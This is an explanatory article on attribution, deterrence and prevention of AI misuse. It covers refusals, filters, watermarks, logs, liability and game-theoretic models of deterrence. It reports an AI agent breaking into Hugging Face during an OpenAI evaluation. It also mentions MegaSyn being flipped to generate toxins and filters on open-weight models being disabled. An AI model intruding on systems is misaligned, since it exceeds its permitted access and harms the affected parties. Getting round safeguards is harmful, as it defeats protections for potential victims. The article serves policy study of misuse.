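# Attribution, deterrence and prevention in AI safety

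## What attribution, deterrence and prevention mean for AI

Attribution, deterrence and prevention are three ways to limit the harm that people do with artificial intelligence (AI). Prevention blocks a harmful act, makes it harder, or stops it from doing damage. Attribution identifies the model, account, person, organisation or state behind an act or output, usually after the event. Deterrence discourages would-be offenders by making them fear punishment or expect to fail. AI companies and governments have tools for each purpose, including models that refuse harmful requests, hidden marks in AI-made images, and records of customers' requests. Several of these tools protect people only if someone acts on the information they provide.

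A fraud case shows where the different tools apply. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably working in or around Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The scammers used it to write and translate messages to their targets and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. Judging by their own messages, they may have dealt with hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

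Suppose one of these scammers asks for a picture of a passport. The model might refuse. If it complies, a filter (a separate program that checks requests and outputs) might block the picture. A request to translate a love letter gives the model and the filter little evidence of a scam. The company's log records the request, the output and the account. An employee who reads the log that day can close the account, but a detective who reads it a year later can only learn who sent what. A watermark, a hidden signal in the picture, becomes useful once the picture has left ChatGPT, because a bank with the right detector could tell that an AI model made the "passport". Prosecution comes last and requires a name, an arrest and a court. In the actual case, the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities,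 but it mentions no arrests.

### Detection and the two kinds of deterrence

Detection means noticing that a harmful act is under way or has happened. It does not require identifying the culprit. For example, a bank can spot a fraud without knowing who committed it.

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that an act will do them more harm than good. Deterrence by punishment relies on people expecting to be identified and sanctioned, so the threat fails if nobody can tell whom to punish. Deterrence by denial relies on making the act unlikely to succeed. Nye calls denial "indifferent to attribution" because it can work on people nobody has identified, such as an anonymous scammer who quits because filters catch everything he sends.

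A filter can prevent an attack by blocking it, and it can deter by denial if potential attackers hear about it and decide not to try. Besides the classical restraints of punishment and denial, Nye counts entanglement, where the attack would hurt the attacker's own economy, and norms, where it would hurt the attacker's reputation. Norms also need some attribution, because the public has to know who was responsible.

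### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes the stages of a misuse, which it calls the misuse chain, and considers where someone could intervene. An actor first needs capabilities, some of them AI (a model that can draw a passport) and some not (a messaging account that looks genuine). The misuse then causes harm in some way, such as through a victim reading a message from that account. The offender and the victim then face the consequences. An intervention can therefore modify capabilities, mitigate harm, or respond to it.

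Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* gives a simpler example: pornographic deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. A company can modify capabilities by blocking sexual images in its generator and keeping the model off the open internet so that users cannot remove the block. A social network can mitigate harm by finding the images and stopping people from sharing them. The response is to cut off the makers' access and prosecute them, partly to deter others.

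Some measures, which Anderljung and Hazell say "amend" the misuse, are applied at the capabilities stage but take effect only at the response stage. For example, a provider could watermark its model's text, or keep a searchable database of everything the model has written, so that it could trace a text to its source if the police brought a warrant. A scammer would still get his text, but an effective response would be more likely, and Anderljung and Hazell expect this to discourage further attempts. They favour such measures partly because honest users hardly notice them, whereas a filter also blocks some legitimate requests. However, they assume the deterrent effect, and it fails if no response follows.

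### A test for sorting the tools

The stage at which a tool is used is therefore a poor guide to what it does. In *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about research on protecting artworks and image models from copying. During training, a developer can keep a model from retaining protected pictures or add a watermark for tracing misuse later, but these methods have only their timing in common. Shi and colleagues sort methods by purpose, and put watermarks and model fingerprints under attribution and accountability. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford leaves watermarks off his list of prevention techniques because they limit the damage from misuse but do not stop it.

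Most tools can be sorted by asking whether they would still reduce harm if nobody acted on what they reveal. "Acting" includes automatic action by someone else's software, such as a platform's filter that removes every watermarked picture.

| Tool | What it is | Does it reduce harm if nobody acts on what it reveals? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines a harmful request | Yes |
| Output filters | A separate program blocks harmful outputs | Yes |
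| Weight security | Protection of the model's parameters (its "weights") against theft | Yes: a thief who fails has no private copy to strip of its refusals |
| Account bans | The provider closes an offender's account | Yes, until the offender opens another, but someone must detect the misuse first |
| Identity verification | The provider checks who a customer is before giving access | Partly: turning away a known fraudster helps at once, a name on file does not |
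| Real-time monitoring | A person or program watches activity as it happens | Only if an alarm triggers a halt |
| Watermarks | A hidden signal in AI output | No: someone must look for the signal and respond to it |
| Provenance metadata | A signed record, attached to a file, of how its makers produced and edited it | No: a viewer or platform must check the record |
| Model fingerprints | A pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that identifies the model or a copy | No: someone must pursue whoever copied or misused it |
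| Logs | A record of requests, outputs and actions, in the hands of whoever runs the system | No: someone must read it |
| Audit trails | Logs that let an outsider reconstruct events and detect tampering | No: an auditor, regulator or court must use them |

Identity verification can serve either prevention or attribution. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers check their users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and firms on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. Turning away a customer who matches is prevention. A passport scan that is only kept on file does not protect a victim, but it makes it much easier for an investigator to identify the user. Account bans are also only partly preventive. Clifford classes them, along with warnings and temporary limits on access, as responses to a first misuse that restrict further misuse, so they do not protect the first victim.

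The test also has a gap, because a log that nobody reads may still deter people, as a dummy camera does, for as long as they believe somebody reads it. They would be deterred by fear of punishment even though nobody is punished, and the effect presumably fades once they see that other offenders face no consequences. Anderljung and Hazell point out that detection often works best when few people know its details, and that speed cameras lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are. But a watermark can't deter people who have never heard of it, so a provider has to publicize its methods to deter offenders, even though it has reason to keep them quiet to catch offenders.

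### One log, two uses

Logs of a model's outputs can help prevent an attack, but only if someone reads them in time. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally penalises toxicity, and reversed that setting. Within a few hours a 2015 MacBook had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the model predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The model ran without a provider, so nobody else had a log of its outputs. Anderljung and Hazell, who retell the case, propose offering such models only through the provider's own servers, where the provider could log each output and the user who asked for it. The police could then "preempt attacks as well as track down perpetrators". They could prevent an attack if they read the log while the user was still ordering chemicals, but after the release they could only use it to attribute the attack.

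Researchers who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) make the same distinction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) separates real-time monitoring, which flags problematic behaviour as it happens, from activity logs, which are analysed afterwards, and adds that visibility of either kind is "not by itself sufficient". When someone reads a log in time to prevent harm, it adds a layer of protection behind refusals and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recommends layering safeguards because one may work where another has failed.

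The slower use depends on what the log holds and how long the developer keeps it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers store an agent's inputs and outputs with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and the identity of the model. They would keep the full record for a set initial period, and longer if an investigation needed it. The paper also suggests restricting which customers may have zero-retention terms, under which the provider keeps nothing.

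### The attribution chain

Between a harm and a punishment lie six steps.

1. Someone notices the harm. Even this can fail. Anderljung and Hazell recount how a Harvard student in 2019 sent the state of Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme, all of them the work of the language model GPT-2. Officials took them seriously until the student told them.
2. An investigator traces the act or output to a model, and so to whoever runs it.
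3. The company that runs the model traces it to an account.
4. Someone connects the account with a person, who may have signed up under a false name.
5. The police reach that person, perhaps through an extradition.
6. A court or another authority imposes a punishment.

One failure is enough to end the pursuit, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances at every step.

The early steps are harder than they look because no single party holds all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence about an AI agent is split. The victim sees the harmful act but not the account behind it, while the company that supplies the model has logs for every account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. In 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack,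 while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was the intruder only when the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a protocol for combining the victim's evidence with the supplier's, but it covers only agents whose model runs on a supplier's servers. If someone runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, no supplier has a log to search.

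The tools in the table reach different points on this chain. Provenance metadata can confirm that a certain program made an image, but *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that this does not settle who is responsible for a harmful use of it. Fingerprints and similar techniques help researchers identify and track models, especially open-weight ones, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people can circumvent them. A watermark may identify just the model or also the account, depending on whether the provider uses one secret key for everybody or a separate key for each account, as Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) explain in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*. They also note that a watermark travels with the output, unlike logs, which stay with the provider. Identity verification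 helps link an account to a person, but none of these tools can enforce penalties.

The person correctly identified as carrying out an attack may still be the wrong one to punish. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes the machine behind an intrusion, the human at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and warns that finding one does not necessarily reveal the next. In his invented example, a Chinese citizen in Greece attacks a US military computer through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and that choosing among them is partly a political judgement. The Cambodian scam raises the same difficulty. OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines,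 and conversations about detention and escape. Some of the people typing may therefore have been victims of trafficking, and convicting them would do little to deter their bosses.

### Who might be deterred

Nye argues that whether deterrence works in cyberspace depends on "who and what". With AI, the easiest people to deter should be users the police can reach, such as someone who makes deepfakes of a classmate using an account in their own name. The authorities can demand the logs and go to the user's home, so all six steps are at least possible.

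Anonymous users can't be held personally responsible while nobody can connect their account with a person, or if they never had an account, but they can still lose things. Nye mentions one punishment that doesn't require identifying the attacker. The victim of a hack publishes the attacker's code and everyone repairs the flaw, which makes an expensive tool worthless. Banning a scammer imposes a similar loss. Beyond that, only denial works on anonymous users. With open-weight models, denial has to come from outside the model because, as Clifford notes, a user can often disable the model's filters by changing a few lines of code. For toxins, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that synthesise chemicals could screen their orders.

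Foreign criminals who have been publicly identified may still be safe from arrest in their home countries, but not always. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports on three men whom US prosecutors accuse of defrauding companies of nearly $130 million. Police arrested them in Europe, and they await extradition. The US Justice Department (2026) counts more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants between March and November 2026, and says its staff helped with raids on scam centres in over ten countries. These totals cover scams and online fraud in general, so they do not show how often tracing by an AI company led to an arrest.

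States control their own police and can shield the people who work for them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which it could do whether or not anyone could arrest him. Governments can also threaten other governments with sanctions or retaliation. Nye thinks major states may be easier to deter from acts of force than criminals are from lesser offences, because states have more to lose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, sets the modest goal of making hostile states' attacks on American AI assets fewer and milder, with threats that stay credible even "when attribution is contested".

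AI developers are easy to identify, so the open question is usually what they did. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, says that logs and audit trails supply the evidence required by the European Union's AI Act and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The law can also put pressure on companies that merely make misuse possible. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of US credit cards, where customers can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A developer that expected to pay for scams run on its model would have a similar reason to improve its filters, which would stop scammers even if no one identified them.

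## When the threat of punishment can stand in for prevention

The threat of punishment can replace a filter or a lock if it makes a crime not worth the risk to the offender. The economist Becker (1974) modelled this decision in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. In this model, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

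An offender who cares only about average returns will act if

gain > p × f

where p is the probability of punishment and f is what the punishment would cost him. Becker expresses every punishment in money, so a prison term costs the prisoner his lost earnings plus a sum for his lost freedom. Suppose a scam would earn $5,000 and the punishment would cost the scammer $100,000. The threat deters him if he puts his chance of punishment above 5%.

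Becker's full version allows for attitudes to risk. The offender's expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is his income from the offence and U is the satisfaction he gets from a given sum of money. Doubling p and doubling f have the same effect on p × f, but people who like risk respond more to the certainty of punishment, and people who dislike risk respond more to its severity. Experienced judges tended to think that certainty matters more, and Becker cites early studies of seven felonies that usually found the same. He infers that offenders, on balance, like risk.

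In theory, a government could deter crime equally well for less money by halving the chance of conviction and doubling the sentence, because it would need fewer police and courts. Becker suggests that this saving explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. But offenders who like risk would commit more crimes after such a change, and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is extreme. A government that can't trace AI misuse therefore can't fully make up for it with longer sentences.

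### Multiplying out the attribution chain

The probability of punishment, p, is the product of the probabilities of the six steps in the attribution chain. In an invented example, someone has a 50% chance of noticing a scam. An investigator then has a 60% chance of tracing it to a model, the model's provider has an 80% chance of tracing it to an account, and the police have a 50% chance of connecting the account with a person. The police have a 30% chance of reaching that person, and a court then has a 70% chance of punishing them. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so p is about 2.5%.

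A better watermark would make it easier to trace the output to a model, while an extradition treaty would help the police reach the scammer. The table shows how much each would help if the other figures stay the same.

| Chance of tracing the scam to a model | Chance of reaching the person | Overall chance of punishment | Expected cost of a $100,000 punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5% | $2,520 |
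| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.8% | $3,780 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.6% | $7,560 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 11.3% | $11,340 |

A scam worth $5,000 is still profitable after the watermark improves, but not once the police can reach most scammers. The better watermark raises the chance of punishment by half, so the gain depends on the other steps. It adds 1.3 percentage points where the police reach few offenders, 3.8 points where they reach nearly all, and nothing where they reach nobody. Even with flawless tracing to the model, the account and the person, the chance of punishment would be only 10.5% if the police reached three offenders in ten.

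The averages also don't show how the chance of being caught differs between offenders. Someone careful enough to strip out a watermark will probably hide his name as well, so his chance may be near zero while a careless user's is much higher. Offenders respond to the odds they believe they face, which may differ from the real ones.

For computer crime in general, the real odds of being caught seem to be lower than these invented ones. *To Catch a Hacker*, a report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues from the US think tank Third Way, compares the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received in 2016 with an estimate of fewer than 1,000 arrests for computer crime that year. That is an arrest rate of about 0.3%, or perhaps 0.05% if only one victim in six complains. By comparison, police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes. With a 0.3% chance of arrest,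 the punishment would have to cost a scammer more than $1.6 million to make a $5,000 scam unprofitable.

This estimate is rough, and the true rate may be higher, because the arrests were largely for hacking while the complaints also covered other online fraud. But counting only the 193,700 complaints that Eoyang and colleagues regard as possible serious breaches or attempts still gives a rate below 0.5%. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had referred using the centre's data. Eoyang and colleagues conclude that the United States should put more effort into pursuing attackers and rely less on defences alone. The same figures also show why defences have had to provide most of the protection.

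### Prevention and accountability in computer security

There is a similar argument in computer security. Mulligan and Schneider (2011), in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity*, consider several doctrines that experts have proposed, including prevention and "deterrence through accountability", and judge that none has proved effective.

Under the doctrine of prevention, engineers should build systems with no exploitable flaws. Hastings (2020), in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, summarizes Mulligan and Schneider's objections. Even if a company's software is perfect, an attacker can trick or recruit an employee, and proving that a system has no flaws is often too expensive. Hastings adds that such a proof holds only if people use the system as its designers assumed, and that manufacturers often have little incentive to pay for security.

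Supporters of accountability compare computer security to home security. Most burglars could get through an ordinary front door, and the risk of jail does more than the lock to keep them out. On this view, computers need good records and users who can be held to account more than they need perfect locks. The comparison is weaker online, because a burglar has to come to the house, while a hacker can stay in a country that won't extradite him. Hastings notes that good logs partly make up for the internet's poor support for attribution, but that prosecutions often have to cross borders. Deterrence can also fail because nobody detects the attack. Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the design of processor chips, are practically invisible to the victim, who has no reason to call the police.

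Mulligan and Schneider would rather treat cybersecurity as a public good, using methods modelled on public health. Hastings objects that this leaves out punishment and puts the whole burden on governments. Hastings wants manufacturers, users, authorities and attackers to share that burden.

An AI provider could offer its riskiest capabilities only to customers it has identified and a court could reach, and give everyone else a more restricted model. It would then rely on the threat of punishment to deter the first group, who have something to lose, and on the model's restrictions to prevent misuse by the rest.

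### Offenders with too little to lose

Some people don't fear the penalty even though they can be identified and held liable. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Shavell shows that such people take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on its safety.

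Criminal penalties help, since a person without money can still lose his freedom. The police can also step in early. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder, so courts can punish an attempt even if nobody dies. But prison sentences have an upper limit too, so someone who already faces life in prison for killing one person risks little more by killing a thousand.

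In Becker's terms, the punishment f stops growing while the harm continues to grow. For an attacker who expects to die in the attack or doesn't care what happens to him afterwards, f is close to zero. Multiplying it by p, the probability of punishment, also gives a result close to zero, even if investigators are certain to identify him. Deterrence by denial may still work on him, through refusals, filters and controls on dangerous materials.

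### Liability after harm, or safety rules before it

Governments face a similar choice when they deal with accidents. They can make people pay for the harm they cause, or they can impose safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If the people running an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose the best precautions. If the regulator knows more, rules are better.
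- **Ability to pay.** Liability gives too little incentive to those who cannot pay for the whole harm.
- **Escape from suit.** It also gives too little incentive to those who may never face a claim, for example because nobody can trace the harm to them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone, including those who never harm anybody.

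Shavell writes about accidents, so his analysis fits AI developers better than scammers. A scammer intends the harm, while a developer would generally prefer that nobody used its model for fraud but may spend too little on preventing it. If we stretch "liability" to include criminal punishment, the four tests give roughly the following results.

| | AI users | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Only the user knows what he intends | The developer knows its model better than a regulator does, but often not its customers' intentions |
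| Ability to pay | Often poor, except for small harms | Good for large firms and ordinary harms, poor for small firms or catastrophes |
| Escape from suit | Easy for anonymous or foreign users | Harder, provided that someone can trace the harm to the model |
| Administrative cost | High, with many small cases in many countries | Lower, with a few firms to sue or inspect |

Even if the police can identify and reach a user, punishment is enough only if the harm he can do is limited. For large developers, liability looks promising for everyday harms but inadequate for catastrophes. Shavell (1983) finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators know too little to set perfect rules and liability is weaker when injurers escape suit or cannot pay.

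### Making developers pay

Lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over harm the systems cause. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over the use of their tools by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published certain information about their models. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but the European Union's revised rules on defective products cover software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Product law still doesn't settle who pays for misuse, because a criminal's use of a model doesn't obviously make the model defective.

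The best argument for developer liability is that it requires fewer steps, since a victim doesn't need to find the scammer's account, name or hiding place. With the invented figures above, the chances that someone notices the scam (0.5), traces it to a model (0.6) and wins in court (0.7) multiply to a 21% chance that the developer has to pay, compared with a 2.5% chance that the scammer is punished. A better watermark would raise the developer's figure to 31.5%. Shavell argues more generally that extending liability to other parties reduces risk if they have assets at stake and some control over the injurer. An AI provider has some of this control because it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Hastings makes a similar case about computer chips, arguing that manufacturers know best how to secure their own products.

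But the same watermark would help victims sue the company that put it there. A liable developer might prefer untraceable outputs and keep as few logs as the law allowed. Liability could therefore weaken attribution unless a separate rule required developers to keep records or mark their outputs. A developer also has little control over an open-weight model after release, because it cannot see how people use their copies or withdraw them. Liability could still influence whether it releases the model at all, but honest users would lose out if it didn't.

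The problem of limited assets also arises on a larger scale. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $10 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would save the public an average of $5 million a year. A developer worth $100 million would save only $50,000 a year in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

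The liability rule can affect whether a developer buys the safeguard. Under strict liability a developer pays however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A developer worth $1.5 billion would save $750,000 a year by buying the safeguard under strict liability, which is less than the safeguard's price. Under a negligence rule that required the safeguard, buying it would remove the developer's liability altogether and save it $1.5 million a year. Shavell finds more generally that firms with limited assets respond better to negligence rules, because taking proper care frees them from all liability. The $100 million developer would still decline the safeguard, because even escaping liability completely would save it only $100,000 a year.

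Governments could also require developers to buy insurance. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't, firms may take even less care than before, because the insurer now pays for the damage. His nuclear company might neglect to train its operators, since an insurer can check equipment more easily than training. An AI insurer could probably test whether a filter was switched on, but would find it harder to judge how well employees investigated its alarms. Direct safety rules avoid this problem, but their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator designs them.

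### The misuse-use tradeoff

Safeguards also get in the way of honest users, a problem that punishment largely avoids. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and suggest judging a measure by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares the measure's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use.

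A model might receive one scam request that leads to $200 of harm for every 1,000 honest requests worth $1 each. The value ratio is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2. A clumsy filter blocks half of the scams and a fifth of the honest requests, so its targetedness ratio is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, so the filter prevents only 50 cents of harm for each dollar of benefit it destroys. If each scam did $2,000 of harm, the same filter would prevent $5 of harm for each dollar of benefit lost.

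Anderljung and Hazell expect measures that come later in the misuse chain to be better targeted, because whoever applies them has more facts. A model's developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from someone testing the network's security, while a detective investigating a break-in knows what the person did with the answer. This is partly why societies usually punish crimes instead of restricting everything criminals might use. Exceptions include drones that hover in place when they reach a forbidden area, and controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

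"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that restrictions on AI capabilities deserve more weight when measures at later stages don't work well enough. Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, for example, because the weapons are hard to defend against and relying on retaliation risks escalation. Restrictions also deserve more weight when the potential harm is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove women's clothes from photographs, had so little legitimate value that society would lose almost nothing by blocking it altogether. Drug-discovery models may do far more good than harm, but the prospect of new chemical weapons still justifies spending a lot on well-targeted safeguards.

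The remaining circumstance is when a measure hardly affects honest users, as with watermarks and other aids to tracing.

Because of this tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell suggest different mixes of measures for different crimes. A fraudulent email written for one particular victim can look just like honest marketing, so a filter would block many legitimate messages. They suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating or restricting users who make them repeatedly. For toxins, they favour blocking outputs above a set level of toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need the information to develop countermeasures.

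## Deterrence when the attacker may be misidentified

Becker's offender compares his gain with the chance of punishment if he commits the crime. If investigators sometimes blame the wrong person, he also has to consider the chance of punishment if he does nothing. Suppose a government will retaliate against a hacker with 40% probability if he attacks and 10% probability if he doesn't, because it may mistake a fault in its own network for his work. Attacking raises his risk by 30 percentage points, and only that increase deters him.

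Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled this problem mathematically, mainly with cyberattacks between states in mind. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, which may point to one attacker or several, or show nothing unusual. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

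The defender can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm when it told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate such an attack. Iran missed a real attack when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or local saboteurs.

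The remaining error is to blame the wrong culprit. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that hackers were taking sensitive data from military networks through Abu Dhabi. The US was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, and investigators on the case, called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed the Iraqis. The US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

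### How one attacker emboldens the others

In the model, an attacker attacks if

gain > added probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation

The added probability depends on every signal the defender might see. In symbols, he attacks if

x > Σ (a − n) × r

where x is his gain as a fraction of what retaliation would cost him. For each signal, a is its probability if he attacks, n is its probability if nobody attacks, and r is the probability that the defender then retaliates against him. The Σ means adding up the results for all the signals.

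The defender wants to punish the attacker but is worse off if it punishes an innocent party, so it retaliates only if it is confident enough about who attacked. Its confidence depends on the evidence and on how often it thinks each suspect attacks.

Suppose two countries, A and B, attack equally often and leave identical traces. After an attack, the defender thinks each is 50% likely to be responsible. If A doubles its rate, it is responsible for two attacks out of three, and the defender's suspicion of B falls to one third. Suppose also that retaliation would cost either country $100 million, and that the defender is as likely to retaliate against a country as it thinks that country is to be responsible. Before A doubled its rate, B would attack only for a gain of more than $50 million, but now it will attack for anything above $33 million.

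B's extra attacks make B a more likely suspect again, so the spiral stops. For example, suppose each country's possible gain from an attack is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. Each country then attacks at half of its opportunities. If the top of A's range rises to $200 million, the model settles with A attacking at 72% of its opportunities and B at 56%, although B has no more to gain than before.

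Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't deter its rivals one at a time. They criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. If smaller adversaries expect less attention and attack more, Chinese and Russian attacks become harder to attribute because there are more plausible suspects.

### False flags

An attacker can also plant evidence against someone else. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

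In the model, the best country for an attacker to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence against such a country is convincing, so it draws suspicion away from the real attacker. The country with the bad reputation can benefit too. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a worldwide infiltration of government and commercial networks, to China, but could not rule out another state working from inside China to mislead them. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, points out that other states' deceptions are a reason to doubt even evidence that looks clear.

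These cases fit the model but don't test it, since nobody knows whether Russia would have attacked the Olympics without North Korea to blame. The deception also eventually failed, because American officials blamed the attack on the GRU.

AI could make false flags more convincing. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how researchers linked a spying program called Careto to Spanish speakers through its slang and the language settings on its developers' computers. Both kinds of clue are fairly easy to fake. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may help investigators by analysing large amounts of complex data, but may hinder them if many attackers use similar AI tools or copy one another's style.

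That would matter most where investigators can identify an attacker only by style. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026) examines I2P, a network that hides its users' locations, and finds that some of its hidden nodes leave no technical trail that could support a credible threat. It recommends identifying attackers by their targets, tools and working rhythms instead. An AI system that could imitate those habits would undermine this method as well.

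### When better attribution backfires

Some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence in the model. The defender can reduce false alarms, which makes each remaining alarm more convincing. It can also detect more attacks, provided that it identifies the newly detected attackers correctly or that detecting them doesn't change how well it tells suspects apart. It can even benefit from missing attacks that it would have noticed but could not have attributed to the culprit. After Solar Sunrise, for instance, the US might have hesitated to punish a real Iraqi attack because teenagers could have been responsible. If the US had never noticed the teenagers' attacks, it could have been more confident that Iraq was to blame.

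Other improvements can backfire. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran may be attacked by Israel or Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is guilty. A third of Israeli attacks go unnoticed and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran can therefore be 76% sure that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli, and certain that one that looks Saudi is Saudi, so it retaliates in both cases.

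Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel too, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking whenever they can.

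Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the US sees signs of a North Korean attack after 75% of real attacks, but also 25% of the time when there has been no attack. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and finds it in a quarter of their attacks. The US is certain that North Korea attacked when the snippet is present, but when it is missing, the US has more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates less often. North Korea's attack rate then rises from 25% to 33%.

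A watermark could have the same effect, though Baliga and colleagues don't discuss AI. Suppose a provider starts watermarking its images, and the watermark usually survives editing. An investigator who finds a forged passport without the watermark will think it less likely that the provider's model made it. A forger who knows how to remove the watermark may then be safer than he was before the provider introduced it.

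These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that improves its methods in secret can only benefit.

### Committing to retaliate

The threat of retaliation can prevent an attack, but once an attack has happened, the defender weighs only the benefits of retaliating against the risk of hitting the wrong party. A defender that can commit itself in advance, for example through standing military orders, should therefore commit to retaliating more often than it would later want to. In the model, every attacker then attacks less.

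But the defender shouldn't promise to retaliate after every signal. In another example, a defender sees either a clear signal or an ambiguous one that is just as likely without an attack as with one. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal doesn't deter attacks, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely (a − n is zero). Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender retaliates 75% of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one, and the attacker doesn't attack when it has little to gain.

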